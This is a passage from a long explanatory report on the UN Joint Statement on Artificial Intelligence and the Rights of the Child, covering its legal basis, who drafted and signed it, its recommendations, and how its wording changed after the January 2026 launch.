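# The UN Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child

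## What is the Joint Statement, and what does it build on?

The Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child is a list of 55 recommendations on how governments, international organisations and companies should treat children when they design, use or regulate AI. Thirteen bodies signed it, most of them part of the United Nations. The text is dated November 2025, and the signatories launched it on 19 January 2026 at the Geneva headquarters of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. According to a notice from the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a signatory that links national parliaments, the aim is AI that is based on children's rights, safety and well-being from design through to deployment (IPU, 2026).

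*High-level launch and signing ceremony of the Joint Statement* (Cosmas Luckyson Zavazava, 2025), ITU's invitation to governments and UN agencies, scheduled an hour and a quarter for the launch, alongside a meeting of ITU's working group on child online protection. This included ten minutes for a "symbolic signing". The signing created no legal duty, because the Joint Statement is soft law, meaning an international text that states expectations without binding anyone to meet them.

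The Joint Statement reached a wider public about a week later through UN News, the UN's news service, under a headline about deepfakes, grooming and "escalating AI threats to children". A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that it looks or sounds real. Grooming means gaining a child's trust in order to sexually abuse them. In *From deepfakes to grooming*, Conor Lennon also reported that offenders were using AI to make explicit fake images of real children, and that this was driving a new form of sexual extortion. Sexual extortion means threatening to spread sexual images of a person, real or fake, to obtain money, more images or sexual acts. Explicit fake images of children are child sexual abuse material, a term that covers any depiction of the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child, whether recorded by a camera or produced by AI.

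ITU's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* is a general text on children's rights, and these dangers take up much less of it than the headline suggests. Child safety is one of its eleven headings and accounts for 12 of the 55 recommendations. Deepfakes come up in one recommendation and grooming in two. The other headings include data protection, discrimination, schooling and the environmental impact of AI, and the preamble describes "unprecedented opportunities for children" before it turns to risks. Much of what makes the UN News story alarming came from outside the document, including the case numbers, which are from a research institute, and the passage on banning under-16s from social media, which concerns Australia. The guidelines that Zavazava describes in the story have four parts, for parents, teachers, regulators and industry, which does not match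 the Joint Statement's layout.

### The Convention and its interpreters

The signatories base their recommendations on the Convention on the Rights of the Child (the Convention), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 20 November 1989 and which came into force on 2 September 1990. States that join undertake to pass laws and take whatever other measures are needed to implement its rights. Those rights can conflict, as UNICEF's text of the *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) shows. Article 19 obliges states to protect children from violence and sexual abuse, while article 13 gives children freedom to seek and share information through any medium they choose, and article 16 protects their privacy and correspondence. So a government that orders a chat service to scan messages for abuse also has to account for children's privacy, and a company that blocks teenagers from a chatbot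 to protect them has to account for their freedom to seek information.

Almost every country is a party to the *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989). The United Nations' record lists 196 parties, more than the UN has members, because the Holy See, the State of Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue have also joined. When Human Rights Watch's *25th Anniversary of the Convention on the Rights of the Child* (2014) appeared, only Somalia, South Sudan and the United States had not joined. The first two did so in 2015. The United States has signed the convention but never ratified it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child* explains, so it is not bound by it. This is an awkward gap for a text about AI because OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are American companies.

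States may also join three optional protocols, which are separate treaties on children in armed conflict, the sale and sexual exploitation of children, and complaints by children whose rights a state has violated.

The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child (the Committee), a group of independent experts, monitors how states carry all this out. It publishes general comments, which explain how it interprets the treaty on a given subject and what it expects states to do as a result. Their subjects include the best interests of the child, business and the environment. General comment No. 25, from 2021, covers the digital environment.

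The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children’s rights* (2021) aims to explain how states should implement the existing Convention in relation to the digital environment. It did not add to the Convention, so Lennon was wrong to write in UN News that in 2021 "new language was attached" to it "to reflect the dangers of the digital age". Amending the treaty is much slower and needs the acceptance of two thirds of the parties. The amendment notices in the UN's treaty record date from 1993 and 1995 and concern only article 43(2), which sets the number of experts on the Committee. *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, an appeal from the campaign group Child Rights International Network (CRIN), more accurately says that the general comment "clarified" how states' obligations apply.

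A state that ratified the treaty in 1990 therefore took on no new duties in 2021. It received the Committee's view of what its existing duties require online, and a government can dispute that interpretation in a way that it could not dispute an article of the treaty.

### Four ideas

Four ideas from the Convention run through the Joint Statement. (The Committee has its own list of four general principles, which overlaps with this one only in part: it also includes non-discrimination and the right to life, survival and development.)

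The Joint Statement defines a child as anyone under 18, leaving out the exception in Article 1 of the Convention for places where national law sets a lower age of majority. This age limit is higher than those usually discussed in debates about the internet. A sixteen-year-old who is old enough for a social media account under Australian law is still a child under the Convention and has every right in it.

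The Convention covers everyone from infants to seventeen-year-olds, and it uses the phrase "evolving capacities" to account for the differences between them. Under article 5, parents may direct and guide a child in exercising his or her rights, but only in a manner that fits what the child is able to do. The Committee treats evolving capacities as a principle that enables children, and holds that it matters especially online, where they act with less supervision. It adds that competence develops unevenly across skills and activities. For example, a fourteen-year-old may be good at managing privacy settings but still be taken in by a stranger's flattery.

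This is one reason for unease about age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age or age range, from checking identity documents to estimating age from a face. At best it yields an age, which is only a rough guide to capacity. The Joint Statement also seems to give less weight to evolving capacities in one place than the general comment it draws on. For the use of a child's personal data, the Committee accepts consent from the child or, depending on age and capacity, from a parent. The corresponding recommendation in ITU's text mentions only parents and other caregivers, so read literally it would treat a seventeen-year-old the same as a toddler.

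Article 3 of the Convention requires the best interests of the child to be "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children by courts, legislatures, administrative authorities and welfare institutions. The word "a", which may have been chosen deliberately, means that a child's best interests carry great weight but other considerations can still outweigh them. Article 21 sets a stricter standard for adoption, where the child's best interests must be "the paramount consideration".

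People can disagree about what a child's best interests require in a given case, since supporters and opponents of a ban can both claim to serve them. The Committee tries to address such disputes through procedure. It says officials should consider all of a child's rights, including access to information as well as protection from harm, and disclose the criteria they used. The Joint Statement has a similar provision for cases where rights seem to compete. It also extends the best-interests test to decisions about AI in the private sphere, though it leaves the state to apply the test.

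Article 12 sets out the right to be heard. A child who is capable of forming views may express them in all matters that affect the child, and adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity, though the views do not decide the matter. The Committee applies this right to the digital environment, saying that states should involve children when they draft rules and make sure that service providers consult children when they develop products. The Committee itself consulted 709 children in 28 countries for General comment No. 25. The Joint Statement applies the right to AI and asks for children to take part at every stage, from policy to the review of finished models.

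### What the Joint Statement adds

The Convention applies to every technology, and the Committee has already explained how it applies online, but the signatories give two reasons for another document. First, the Convention and its protocols "do not directly address AI". Second, although General comment No. 25 treats AI as part of the digital environment, the signatories see a need to consolidate existing guidance and add more where it falls short, so that states can regulate effectively.

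The first reason is true but proves little on its own, because the Convention does not directly address the internet either, and general comments exist to apply it to such subjects. What the Committee could have known in 2021 matters more. General comment No. 25 mentions AI near the start, in a long list between virtual reality and robotics, and several of its provisions fit AI well. The Committee wants states to make companies assess how their products and policies affect each of the rights in the Convention, through child rights impact assessments, and publish the results. It also wants states to ban by law the profiling of children of any age for commercial purposes, and to ensure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's behaviour or emotions. But it finished the text in early 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, and was thinking mostly of platforms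 that sort, recommend and advertise. The Joint Statement has recommendations on AI-generated abuse material, children's emotional attachment to systems that imitate people, and the use of children's data to train language models.

Consolidation is the stronger of the two reasons. One endnote lists about twenty relevant texts, from the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and two treaties on child labour to 2024 UN resolutions on military AI and cybercrime. An official in a small ministry is unlikely to read them all, so a dozen-page document that pulls them together is useful even if little in it is new.

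### Was it the first?

ITU went further in the concept note attached to Zavazava's invitation, which presents the Joint Statement as "the first international document dedicated specifically to child rights in the context of AI". As worded, this claim is false, because UNICEF's 2021 *Policy Guidance on AI for Children*, which the Joint Statement cites in its endnotes, came earlier.

UNICEF, the UN's children's fund, had begun that work with the government of Finland in 2019. In September 2020 it released a draft, *Policy guidance on AI for children*, with nine requirements drawn from the Convention, including safety, privacy, fairness, inclusion and accountability, and recommendations under each for governments and businesses. The drafting involved workshops with more than 200 experts and officials from 39 countries, and almost 250 children in five countries. A review of 19 national AI strategies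 had persuaded UNICEF that such guidance was missing, since most of them barely mentioned children except in connection with education, health and privacy. UNICEF thanked three ITU staff members, among others, for their comments.

Eight organisations then tested the draft, and Scotland's government adopted it as part of its national AI strategy. UNICEF released version 2.0 at its online *Global Forum on AI for Children*, held on 30 November and 1 December 2021. Two weeks earlier, UNICEF's *Growing up in an AI world* (2021) had described the project as "the UN's first AI policy guidance focused on children". UN News covered the project at the time in *Digital Child's Play*, for which Lennon, who reported on the Joint Statement four years later, interviewed two UNICEF experts.

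UNICEF's earlier draft opens with the remark that AI is transforming the world and "affecting present and future generations of children". The preamble of the Joint Statement repeats that sentence almost word for word and cites UNICEF, but applies it to information technology in general, "including AI".

UNICEF continued this work after 2021 and published a third version of its *Guidance on AI and children* in December 2025, after the date on the Joint Statement but before the Statement's launch. The guidance now has ten requirements, with new material on AI companions, AI-generated abuse images, child labour in the AI supply chain, environmental harm and armed conflict. Most of these subjects are also in the Joint Statement, which is unsurprising because UNICEF helped to lead the drafting of both. *Key updates from global efforts on child online protection* (2026), a set of UNICEF slides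 presenting the new version, was among the papers for the ITU working group meeting on 19 January at which the Joint Statement was launched.

The Joint Statement appears to be the first text on children and AI that such a wide group of international bodies has signed together. Its signatories include a treaty committee, a labour organisation, a disarmament office and an association of parliaments. UNICEF's earlier guidance was the work of one agency, and the 2020 draft carried a disclaimer that it did not necessarily reflect even UNICEF's own policies. That guidance was aimed mainly at governments and businesses, while the Joint Statement also has recommendations for UN bodies and civil society.

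## Who wrote it, and who signed it?

The idea for the Joint Statement came from Sophie Kiladze, a Georgian law professor and former member of parliament. She was then Vice-Chair of the Committee and has since become its Chair. In early 2024 she raised AI with her colleagues, and they set up a working group with her as coordinator. In September 2024 the Committee held an event in Geneva with ITU, the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates and the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). Afterwards Kiladze proposed that several international organisations write recommendations together. She described this in a speech printed in *Child Rights and Digital Environment, including AI* (2025), the summary of a conference in Tbilisi.

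### The Tbilisi conference

Grigol Robakidze University, where Kiladze teaches, hosted the conference from 10 to 12 March 2025. About 1,200 children and adults from some 60 countries registered, many to follow it online. By then ITU was coordinating work on the text with seven other bodies: the Committee, UNICRI, UNESCO, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the UN Special Representative on Violence against Children, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, and the Council of Europe. The eight bodies discussed a first draft with other participants in a closed session.

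The group changed a good deal over the next ten months. Six of the eight signed in January 2026, but the UN Office on Drugs and Crime and the Council of Europe did not. Neither ITU nor Kiladze explained why when announcing the text. The Council of Europe's influence still shows in the statement. Several endnotes cite its 2024 treaty on AI, and two recommendations use the treaty's phrase "activities within the lifecycle of AI systems".

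Seven other signatories joined the original six. The most surprising is UNICEF, because Zavazava says that ITU, the Committee and UNICEF jointly led a year-long drafting process, yet UNICEF was not on Kiladze's list in March. Two of its specialists attended the conference, so it may already have been involved informally. Some of the other newcomers probably account for passages readers might not expect in a text on children and AI. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has long worked against child labour, which the statement mentions twice under child safety. A recommendation on military AI fits the work of the UN's disarmament office and its envoy for children in armed conflict.

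### What 5Rights contributed

The 5Rights Foundation, a British campaign group founded by the film director and peer Beeban Kidron, claims a larger role in the process than the UN bodies give it. Its *Children are not test subjects* describes "a year of engagement led by 5Rights", which included co-hosting the Tbilisi conference and organising joint submissions from other groups. But the conference summary names only the university as host, and Irakli Beridze, who heads UNICRI's AI centre, thanked Kiladze and the university's rector for co-hosting. The claim to have led the engagement is also hard to reconcile with Zavazava's account, unless it refers only to the campaigners' side of the work.

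It is easier to believe that 5Rights influenced the content. Kidron sent a speech to Tbilisi, and Marie-Ève Nadeau, the group's head of international advocacy, contributed to two panels. Nadeau argued that companies should have to assess the risks to children before they release an AI product. She also said that 5Rights had chaired the drafting committee for General comment No. 25, which may be one reason the Joint Statement follows that text so closely. 5Rights was due to launch its Children & AI Design Code in Berlin a week after the conference, and it now says that the Joint Statement echoes the code. It also interprets the Joint Statement as barring untested AI from any contact with children, which is stronger than the wording.

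Another campaigner, Nathalie Meurens of Terre des Hommes Netherlands, a charity that works against child exploitation, wanted all AI-generated abuse material to be a crime. She objected to a position of EU governments that would have let member states permit some of it for personal use. The Joint Statement recommends that states explicitly criminalise abuse involving AI-generated material and has no exception for personal use.

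### What the children asked for

Children answered three questions in Tbilisi: what governments, companies, schools and others should do, how children could have more say in decisions about AI, and what they wanted the Joint Statement to recommend. *Child Rights and Digital Environment, including AI* prints 35 answers, 28 from Georgia and the rest from Liberia, Malta, Germany, South Korea, and Trinidad and Tobago. These answers came from fewer than 35 children, because some answered more than one question.

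In its invitation, ITU says that the drafters gave due weight to the voices of "numerous children from all five regions of the United Nations". The printed answers cover all five regions, but thinly. The only child from Latin America and the Caribbean is a fifteen-year-old from Trinidad and Tobago. Unless ITU also consulted other children, this consultation was much smaller than the Committee's for General comment No. 25.

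Several recommendations in the final text are similar to the children's wishes. Maja, a sixteen-year-old from Malta, wanted chatbots to be regulated much more strictly or even abolished, because young children might become attached to them and follow all their suggestions. The Joint Statement recommends safeguards against "unhealthy emotional attachment" to AI that imitates people. Diana, fifteen, from Georgia, proposed involving children in six stages of AI development, from planning to reporting, and the Joint Statement recommends their participation at all stages. Charlotta, sixteen, from Germany, thought schools should teach pupils to use AI responsibly instead of banning it, and the Joint Statement recommends including AI literacy in school curricula.

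It is hard to know how much credit the children deserve for this, since many adults at the conference wanted the same things and the published summary does not include the March draft. Other suggestions were not adopted. Diana also wanted a global database of AI-related crimes, and Tamar, a seventeen-year-old from Georgia, thought parents should strictly monitor every device a child owns. The drafters could not have satisfied everyone, since Nini, a sixteen-year-old who was also from Georgia, wanted safety tools that did not invade children's privacy.

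### Governments and companies

Zavazava says more than 60 institutions contributed to the drafting, including governments and "major technology companies", but his invitation doesn't name any of those governments or companies. The Joint Statement presents its contributors as two pages of logos, which don't show whether a company proposed a paragraph or only sent someone to a meeting.

The list of participants in the Tbilisi conference gives a better idea of who was present while the text was being developed. Those from business included Laura Higgins, a safety director at the gaming platform Roblox, and Kay Poh Gek Vasey of k-ID, a company that sells age checks and parental-consent tools. The officials included a major from the Emirati interior ministry's child protection centre, a lawyer from France's data protection authority, and a department head from Georgia's Digital Governance Agency.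 Their attendance does not show that any of them contributed to the text.

Some co-signatories also have their own partnerships with companies and governments. Beridze told the conference that UNICRI was working with Disney on AI literacy for children, and had worked with the Emirati interior ministry to set up AI for Safer Children, a programme that helps police in more than 120 countries tackle online abuse.

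Companies know what is technically feasible, and this may have made the text more useful. The recommendation on audits, for example, is unusually detailed for a UN document. It mentions classifiers, models that sort content into categories such as harmful and harmless, and adversarial testing, in which testers feed a system harmful input to see how it behaves.

Companies may have used their access to soften the wording. Kidron warned in Tbilisi that "private businesses with narrow commercial interests" were developing most AI, and she accused the technology sector of defending its freedom through lobbying and lawsuits. Some of the statement's language is soft. For instance, states "should consider requiring" age assurance, and only where it is necessary and proportionate. But this is weak evidence of corporate influence, because privacy advocates would have wanted the same caution, governments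 rarely welcome new obligations, and a company like k-ID would gain from a firmer demand. Finding out who asked for what would require comparing successive drafts.

Companies and governments may have helped write the text, but none signed it. Any that contributed could therefore influence the recommendations without promising to follow them.

### The ceremony

The launch of the Joint Statement was a side event at the 24th meeting of ITU's working group on child online protection. *24th Meeting of Council Working Group on Child Online Protection Concludes* (2026), a notice from RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, reports that Stella Chubiyo Erebor of Nigeria chaired the meeting and that the group spent the rest of the day on subjects such as children's data, illegal content, screen time and digital literacy. ITU submitted the Joint Statement to the group "for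 information", and the governments represented there did not have to approve it.

The agenda reserved the signing for "co-signing organizations" and followed it with a group photo, a panel discussion and closing remarks that included "reflections from a child". According to IPU, its Secretary General, Martin Chungong, stressed at the event that offenders disproportionately target girls with AI-made sexual images and online harassment. He also cited the signatories' range of fields, from telecommunications to disarmament, as evidence that international cooperation remained the best way to deal with a technology that crosses borders.

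A child named Emma asked for a protective mode for AI applications that would let children take part safely instead of shutting them out, according to Torsten Krause in *Artificial intelligence to advance children's rights*. Krause wrote this account for Stiftung Digitale Chancen, a German foundation that supported the Joint Statement, and he thinks that following the statement's guidance would fulfil her wish. This seems a little optimistic. The statement favours age-appropriate systems and warns against cutting children off from suitable information, but it does not recommend a separate mode for children. A company could also use the age assurance mentioned in the statement to keep children out altogether.

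### The thirteen co-signatories

| Co-signatory | What it does |
|---|---|
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | UN agency for telecommunications, which also publishes guidelines on child online protection |
| UN Committee on the Rights of the Child | Independent experts who monitor how states carry out the Convention |
| UNICEF | The UN's children's fund, which runs aid and development programmes |
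| International Labour Organization (ILO) | UN agency that sets labour standards, including treaties against child labour |
| Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) | Worldwide organisation of national parliaments |
| UNESCO | UN agency for education, science and culture, which issued a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 |
| UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) | UN institute for research and training on crime and justice |
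| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) | Part of the UN secretariat that supports disarmament efforts |
| Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights | The UN's main human rights office |
| Special Representative for Children and Armed Conflict | Envoy of the UN Secretary-General who reports on abuses against children in war |
| Special Representative on Violence against Children | Envoy of the UN Secretary-General who promotes the prevention of such violence |
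| Special Rapporteur on the sale, sexual exploitation and sexual abuse of children | Independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council |
| Safe Online | Fund that finances work to protect children from online sexual exploitation and abuse |

It is wrong to describe the Joint Statement as the work of thirteen UN agencies, because IPU and Safe Online are not UN agencies. IPU was founded in 1889, more than half a century before the UN. Krause makes a related mistake by leaving Safe Online out of the list and calling the rest United Nations organisations. The UN signatories also differ from one another, because the Special Rapporteur and the Committee's members are independent experts who speak for themselves and not for the UN as a whole.

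The co-branding organisations are a separate, larger group that lent their names to the text but are not among the thirteen. Krause's foundation is one of them. Zavazava's invitation of 24 December 2025 gives their number as "over 60", but ITU's publication page and Krause both give it as "more than 50". Some organisations may have dropped out before the launch. Or the invitation may simply have mixed up two groups, because it also gives "over 60" as the number of institutions that contributed to the drafting.

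### Did any state sign?

No state co-signed the statement. IPU comes closest to representing states, but its members are parliaments, and its signature does not commit them to passing any laws. ITU invited the administrations of all its member states to the launch and listed "commitment to implement recommendations at national and institutional levels" among the outcomes it expected. The signing gave governments no way to make such a commitment. However, UN News (2026) reported that seventeen countries joined a separate coalition on children's rights and AI the following July.

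Some reports nevertheless say that Slovakia took part in the signing. The Slovak government does not appear to have published an account of the ceremony, and ITU's list and agenda rule out a Slovak signature. A Slovak official may well have attended, in person or online, since the event was open to all member states.

The statement could be confused with a joint statement that Slovakia adopted a few months earlier on almost the same subject. Radoslav Štefánek, the Slovak government's commissioner for AI, describes the Slovak statement in *Záväzok Slovenska k ochrane detí na internete v ére umelej inteligencie* ("Slovakia's commitment to protecting children on the internet in the era of artificial intelligence"), a paper from October 2025. He had called two round tables, on 13 August and 1 October, with police, prosecutors, ministries, the data protection office, the commissioner for children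 and others. After the first, the Slovak Bar Association analysed the gaps in existing law on the use of children's likenesses and personal data. At the second, participants adopted a *spoločné vyhlásenie* ("joint statement" or "joint declaration"). They undertook to apply existing laws more effectively and to consider a special law on protecting children online, including an age limit for social networks. Several institutions also took on tasks due by December 2025, such as looking into state-run apps for age verification and parental control. The paper does not mention ITU or its text.

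On 30 June 2026 the investment and informatisation ministry presented a bill for the special law, according to Rádio RSI English's *Slovakia Proposes New Law to Protect Children in Digital Space*. The bill would set a minimum age of 15 for high-risk digital services, and users would prove their age through the EU's digital identity wallet. It would also strengthen parental controls and give minors a right to erase their digital footprint. It covers AI services, games, gambling-like features and child influencers, and its rules depend on the risk a service poses rather than naming particular apps. The bill leaves cyberbullying to a separate law.

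The ministry says it does not aim to ban children from using technology, and that it consulted secondary-school pupils, paediatricians, platform representatives and others. Veronika Remišová, a member of parliament who once headed the ministry, called the plan a chaotic and badly prepared ban on social networks for under-15s. At the start of July, other ministries were only beginning to review the bill. It grew out of round tables held in 2025, before the Geneva launch, so the Joint Statement can hardly have prompted it.

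## What does it ask governments, companies and UN bodies to do?

The Joint Statement groups its 55 recommendations under 11 numbered headings and letters them, so 4(c) is the third recommendation on child safety. Heading 1 has ten recommendations for states, and heading 2 has three for UN bodies and other international organisations. The other nine headings are organised by subject. By a rough count of ITU's text, twenty of the 55 recommendations are for states alone and about five give companies something to do, two of them jointly with states. One encourages civil society groups to join advisory bodies and AI ethics committees. Nearly half, such as one that begins "AI is harnessed to combat climate change", don't specify who should act.

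### Governments

Under Heading 1, states should pass the necessary laws, put a specific authority in charge of children's rights in relation to AI, collect data for planning, and provide enough money. They should also set up ways to identify and reduce the risks of AI systems, including child rights impact assessments, and publish the assessments in a form children can understand. Children whose rights an AI system has violated should have access to remedies and to a justice system suited to their age.

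Recommendation 1(c) concerns parliaments, which can pass laws, question ministers, control budgets and draw public attention to a subject. IPU highlights this recommendation and the one to train members of parliament. The endnotes to both cite an October 2024 resolution in which IPU's members urged parliaments to develop legal frameworks for AI quickly.

Under heading 3, states have two further tasks that affect companies. The first is to protect children within their territory from violations by third parties, and to make clear that they expect every company based there to respect children's rights in all its AI work. This division is useful because children often use products from companies in other countries. A child's own government is responsible for protecting her, and the company's home government should tell the company what it expects. The second is to make individuals and organisations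 legally responsible for harming children through AI, in proportion to the seriousness of what they did or failed to do. The Joint Statement does not specify whether a company should be liable for any harm its system causes or only for harm caused by carelessness.

It is slightly unclear which states the recommendations are meant for. The opening paragraph appeals to "States parties to the Convention", which would leave out the United States, but the recommendations refer only to "States".

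### Companies

The Joint Statement asks companies that develop or deploy AI to be open about how their systems work at every stage, from design to use. It doesn't specify who should receive this information or how detailed it should be, so a company could claim to comply with either a one-page notice for parents or a long technical report. The statement also asks companies to give children and their parents a child-friendly way to report problems, and to take responsibility for dealing with those problems.

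The most demanding recommendation, 3(e), calls on companies to carry out regular audits and child rights impact assessments of their AI systems to prevent, find and reduce harmful effects on children's rights. It is based on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. The Joint Statement's examples are safeguards that keep inputs and outputs suitable for a child's age, classifiers for harmful content, and tests of how children use a product, including adversarial testing. But it introduces these with "This can refer to", so a company could leave all of them out and still claim to have done an audit.

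Nor does 3(e) mention publishing the results or having outsiders check them. In General comment No. 25, the Committee wanted companies to publish their assessments. The public access provision in heading 1 might also cover company assessments, but it is part of a recommendation about what states should set up, so a company could reasonably take it to mean only the state's own assessments.

### Child safety

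Heading 4 begins with a broad recommendation to prevent and address all AI-related violence against children and exploitation of them. Its list of harmful content includes child sexual abuse material, deepfakes, hate speech, gambling, misinformation aimed at children, and material that promotes self-harm or eating disorders. These differ greatly in seriousness, and some are legal for adults in many countries, but the list does not rank them.

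Under recommendation 4(b), states should criminalise, investigate and punish all online sexual abuse or exploitation of children that involves AI. This covers abuse material that AI has generated or altered, grooming for the purpose of a sexual offence, and child labour. Under the same recommendation, measures to keep children away from certain content must meet the conditions that human rights law sets for restricting freedom of expression, and must take children's evolving capacities into account.

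Under 4(c), states might require age assurance for social media, educational technology, video streaming and gaming services, but only where it is necessary, proportionate and consistent with data protection.

Several recommendations are about product design. AI systems "likely to impact children" should have privacy and safety built in, including filters against violent or harmful material, but these protections should not stop children from finding age-appropriate information. AI that imitates human interaction should have safeguards against unhealthy emotional attachment, though the statement does not define "unhealthy". Developers should choose training data responsibly. During development, they should also stress-test their models repeatedly and protect them against misuse.

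Under recommendation 4(e), companies should not let marketing tools or recommendation algorithms target children with harmful or illegal content. This is weaker than the Committee's position in 2021, when it wanted states to ban all profiling of children for commercial purposes. A toy advertisement aimed at a nine-year-old because of the videos she had watched would be compatible with 4(e), although it might conflict with the general recommendation against commercial exploitation under heading 5.

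Recommendation 4(i) also asks platforms to detect cyberbullying, exploitation and grooming early, identify the users responsible and stop them, with human oversight. It adds that restrictions should take account of children's privacy and freedom of expression, but does not mention encrypted messages. Under heading 5, the statement recommends encryption to keep children's data secure. It does not acknowledge that encryption can conflict with detection, since platforms cannot read encrypted messages in transit.

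The last three recommendations on safety cover what happens after harm. States should provide confidential ways for children to report it, psychological and social services for victims, and specialised services for "children in conflict with the law who are affected by AI systems". That last phrase is vague, but it seems to be the only one that could help a fourteen-year-old who has made a sexual deepfake of a classmate, since 4(b) treats him only as an offender.

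### Data protection

Heading 5 has only four recommendations. Presumably it is states that should adopt age-appropriate privacy laws, with independent oversight and remedies, and explain them in a way children can follow. AI systems should collect only the data they need, and only after a parent or caregiver has given informed consent. Those who hold children's data, including biometric data such as face scans, should protect it with measures like secure storage and regular audits.

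The fourth recommendation, 5(d), could have the largest consequences for AI companies. It calls for protecting children from commercial exploitation, including by businesses that make money from their data and attention, and by those that train AI on children's data without consent. A developer who gathers text and pictures from the web can't easily tell which of them come from children, let alone ask the parents. Following the recommendation would therefore require large changes to how companies collect training data. It does not address whether companies should delete data they have already used or retrain their models.

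### War, disability and the environment

In UN News, Lennon summarised the statement in nine points, which match the statement's first nine headings. He left out the last two headings, on training and education, although elsewhere in the article he reported the lack of AI literacy as a problem. He gave bias and the environment one point each and did not mention war or disability.

On war, 4(h) calls for strict human control over AI in all decisions about hostilities or the use of force. It also calls for safeguards against the use of AI as a weapon in ways that disproportionately affect children, such as autonomous weapons in conflict zones. It does not recommend banning such weapons. Heading 4 also covers AI-generated content that promotes the recruitment of children by armed groups.

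Heading 7 is about children whom AI might serve badly or not at all. The Joint Statement says AI tools should be available in many languages and accessible to disabled children, girls, indigenous children and children in remote areas. It calls for universal design, which means making a product usable by people with different abilities from the start instead of adapting it later, both for ordinary products and for assistive AI that helps with learning or communication. It also recommends checking AI systems for biases related to gender, race, ethnicity, disability, belief and language. This heading balances heading 4, since a company that dealt with every danger by excluding children would not be following heading 7.

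The Joint Statement recommends promoting AI for climate modelling and energy efficiency. It also calls for assessing and reducing the harm AI does through its carbon emissions, energy use and mining for raw materials, with children's rights in mind. These aims can conflict, and the statement doesn't explain how to decide whether a particular data centre's benefits outweigh its harms.

Heading 10 covers training for officials, members of parliament, teachers, social workers, psychologists, police officers, prosecutors and judges, as well as for company leaders and AI designers, who should learn about children's rights. Heading 11 recommends AI literacy in school curricula and outside school, guidance for parents, public campaigns and support for research on AI ethics. Its recommendation on using AI in education includes the sensible condition that such use be appropriate and based on evidence.

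Under heading 8, children's participation extends to developing and reviewing AI models. The drafters may have consulted young people more widely than the answers printed after the Tbilisi conference suggest. Those answers came from six countries, but ITU's *Outcome of the twenty-fourth meeting of the Council Working Group* (2026) says the process involved young people from more than 15.

### UN bodies

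The statement gives international organisations the shortest list of recommendations. It asks them to include children's rights in all their AI policies, create or strengthen a unit or contact point responsible for the subject, and produce further guidance and standards. Most of the co-signatories are part of the UN, so they could start on these recommendations without waiting for governments or companies. They did not commit to a start date or to reporting on their progress.

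### How strong is the wording?

There are two English versions of the Joint Statement, both dated November 2025. The wording at the launch was generally stronger than in the version ITU was offering by June 2026, which mostly uses "encouraged" and "should". The differences are clearest in the recommendations to states:

| Recommendation | Wording at the launch | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Heading 1, governance | States "are urged to" act | States are "encouraged" to act |
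| 4(b), abuse involving AI | "States explicitly criminalize" it | States "should" criminalise it |
| 4(c), age assurance | States "can consider requiring" it | States "should consider requiring" it |

Age assurance is an exception, because "should consider" is slightly firmer than "can consider". Both versions are still among the weakest recommendations, since a government could follow either one by thinking about age assurance and deciding against it.

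The launch version was also firmer towards companies, stating that they "shall" conduct audits and that AI systems "must" have privacy and safety built in. None of these verbs created a legal duty, but a reluctant minister will find encouragement easier to ignore than an urgent appeal.

It is unclear why ITU changed the wording. At the working group meeting on the day of the launch, Australia asked whether governments could review the statement before it was signed, and Brazil stressed that the group should be able to analyse it. Zavazava replied that such documents were operational and "do not create obligations for Member States". ITU's secretariat said it had discussed the project with the group in February 2025 and given an update in September. At the end of the meeting, the United States observed that the statement included "policy-oriented language addressed to States", although ITU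 had presented it as an operational initiative among UN bodies. These complaints may well have led to the milder wording, but the report of the meeting does not mention any plan to revise the statement.

Two translations that were online in the weeks after the launch follow the stronger version, but each differs from it in places. The French text, ITU's *Déclaration commune sur l'intelligence artificielle et les droits de l'enfant*, uses "vérification de l'âge" for age assurance, which suggests a stricter check than estimating someone's age from a face. It also uses "évaluations contradictoires" for adversarial testing, which a French lawyer might take to mean assessments in which both sides present their arguments. The Spanish text, ITU's *Declaración conjunta sobre inteligencia artificial y derechos del niño*, requires states to take the child's best interests into account but omits "as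 a primary consideration", which is the main point of the principle. These differences are probably translation errors.

### Does it keep untested AI away from children?

5Rights Foundation uses much stronger language, saying that the Joint Statement "mandates" privacy and safety by design, and safeguards against harmful recommendations and emotional attachment. "Mandates" was a fair paraphrase of the "must" in the launch version, but it suggests a legal requirement and does not fit the later wording.

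The group's other claim is harder to defend. It says the statement makes clear that AI systems "must never interact with or impact children" unless developers have rigorously tested them before deployment and designed them to respect children's rights. Neither version recommends this. The statement recommends that companies conduct "regular" audits, which could take place before or after release, and its recommendation on stress-testing during development sets no standard that a model must pass. A company that released a chatbot in March and assessed its effects on children in June would go against the spirit of the text without breaking any rule in it.

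5Rights could reply that the bar follows from the recommendations taken together, because a company can hardly prevent harm to children from a product it has never tested. That is a good argument for governments to require testing before release, but it doesn't show that the co-signatories recommended it. They had a model for a firmer rule in the work of an expert panel advising the UN Secretary-General, which concluded in 2024, in a passage 5Rights quotes, that nobody should experiment on children with AI. The Joint Statement cites the panel's final report in three endnotes but does not repeat this conclusion.

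*UN bodies issue joint statement on AI and children's rights*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, is closer to the statement's text. It presents the statement as guidance that brings together existing norms and offers reference points for future regulation.

### An example: a chatbot used by thirteen-year-olds

Suppose a company offers a general chatbot that helps with homework and makes conversation. It was not designed for children, but many thirteen-year-olds use it. The table shows the main recommendations that would apply. Where a recommendation doesn't specify who should act, the table assigns it to whoever could most obviously carry it out.

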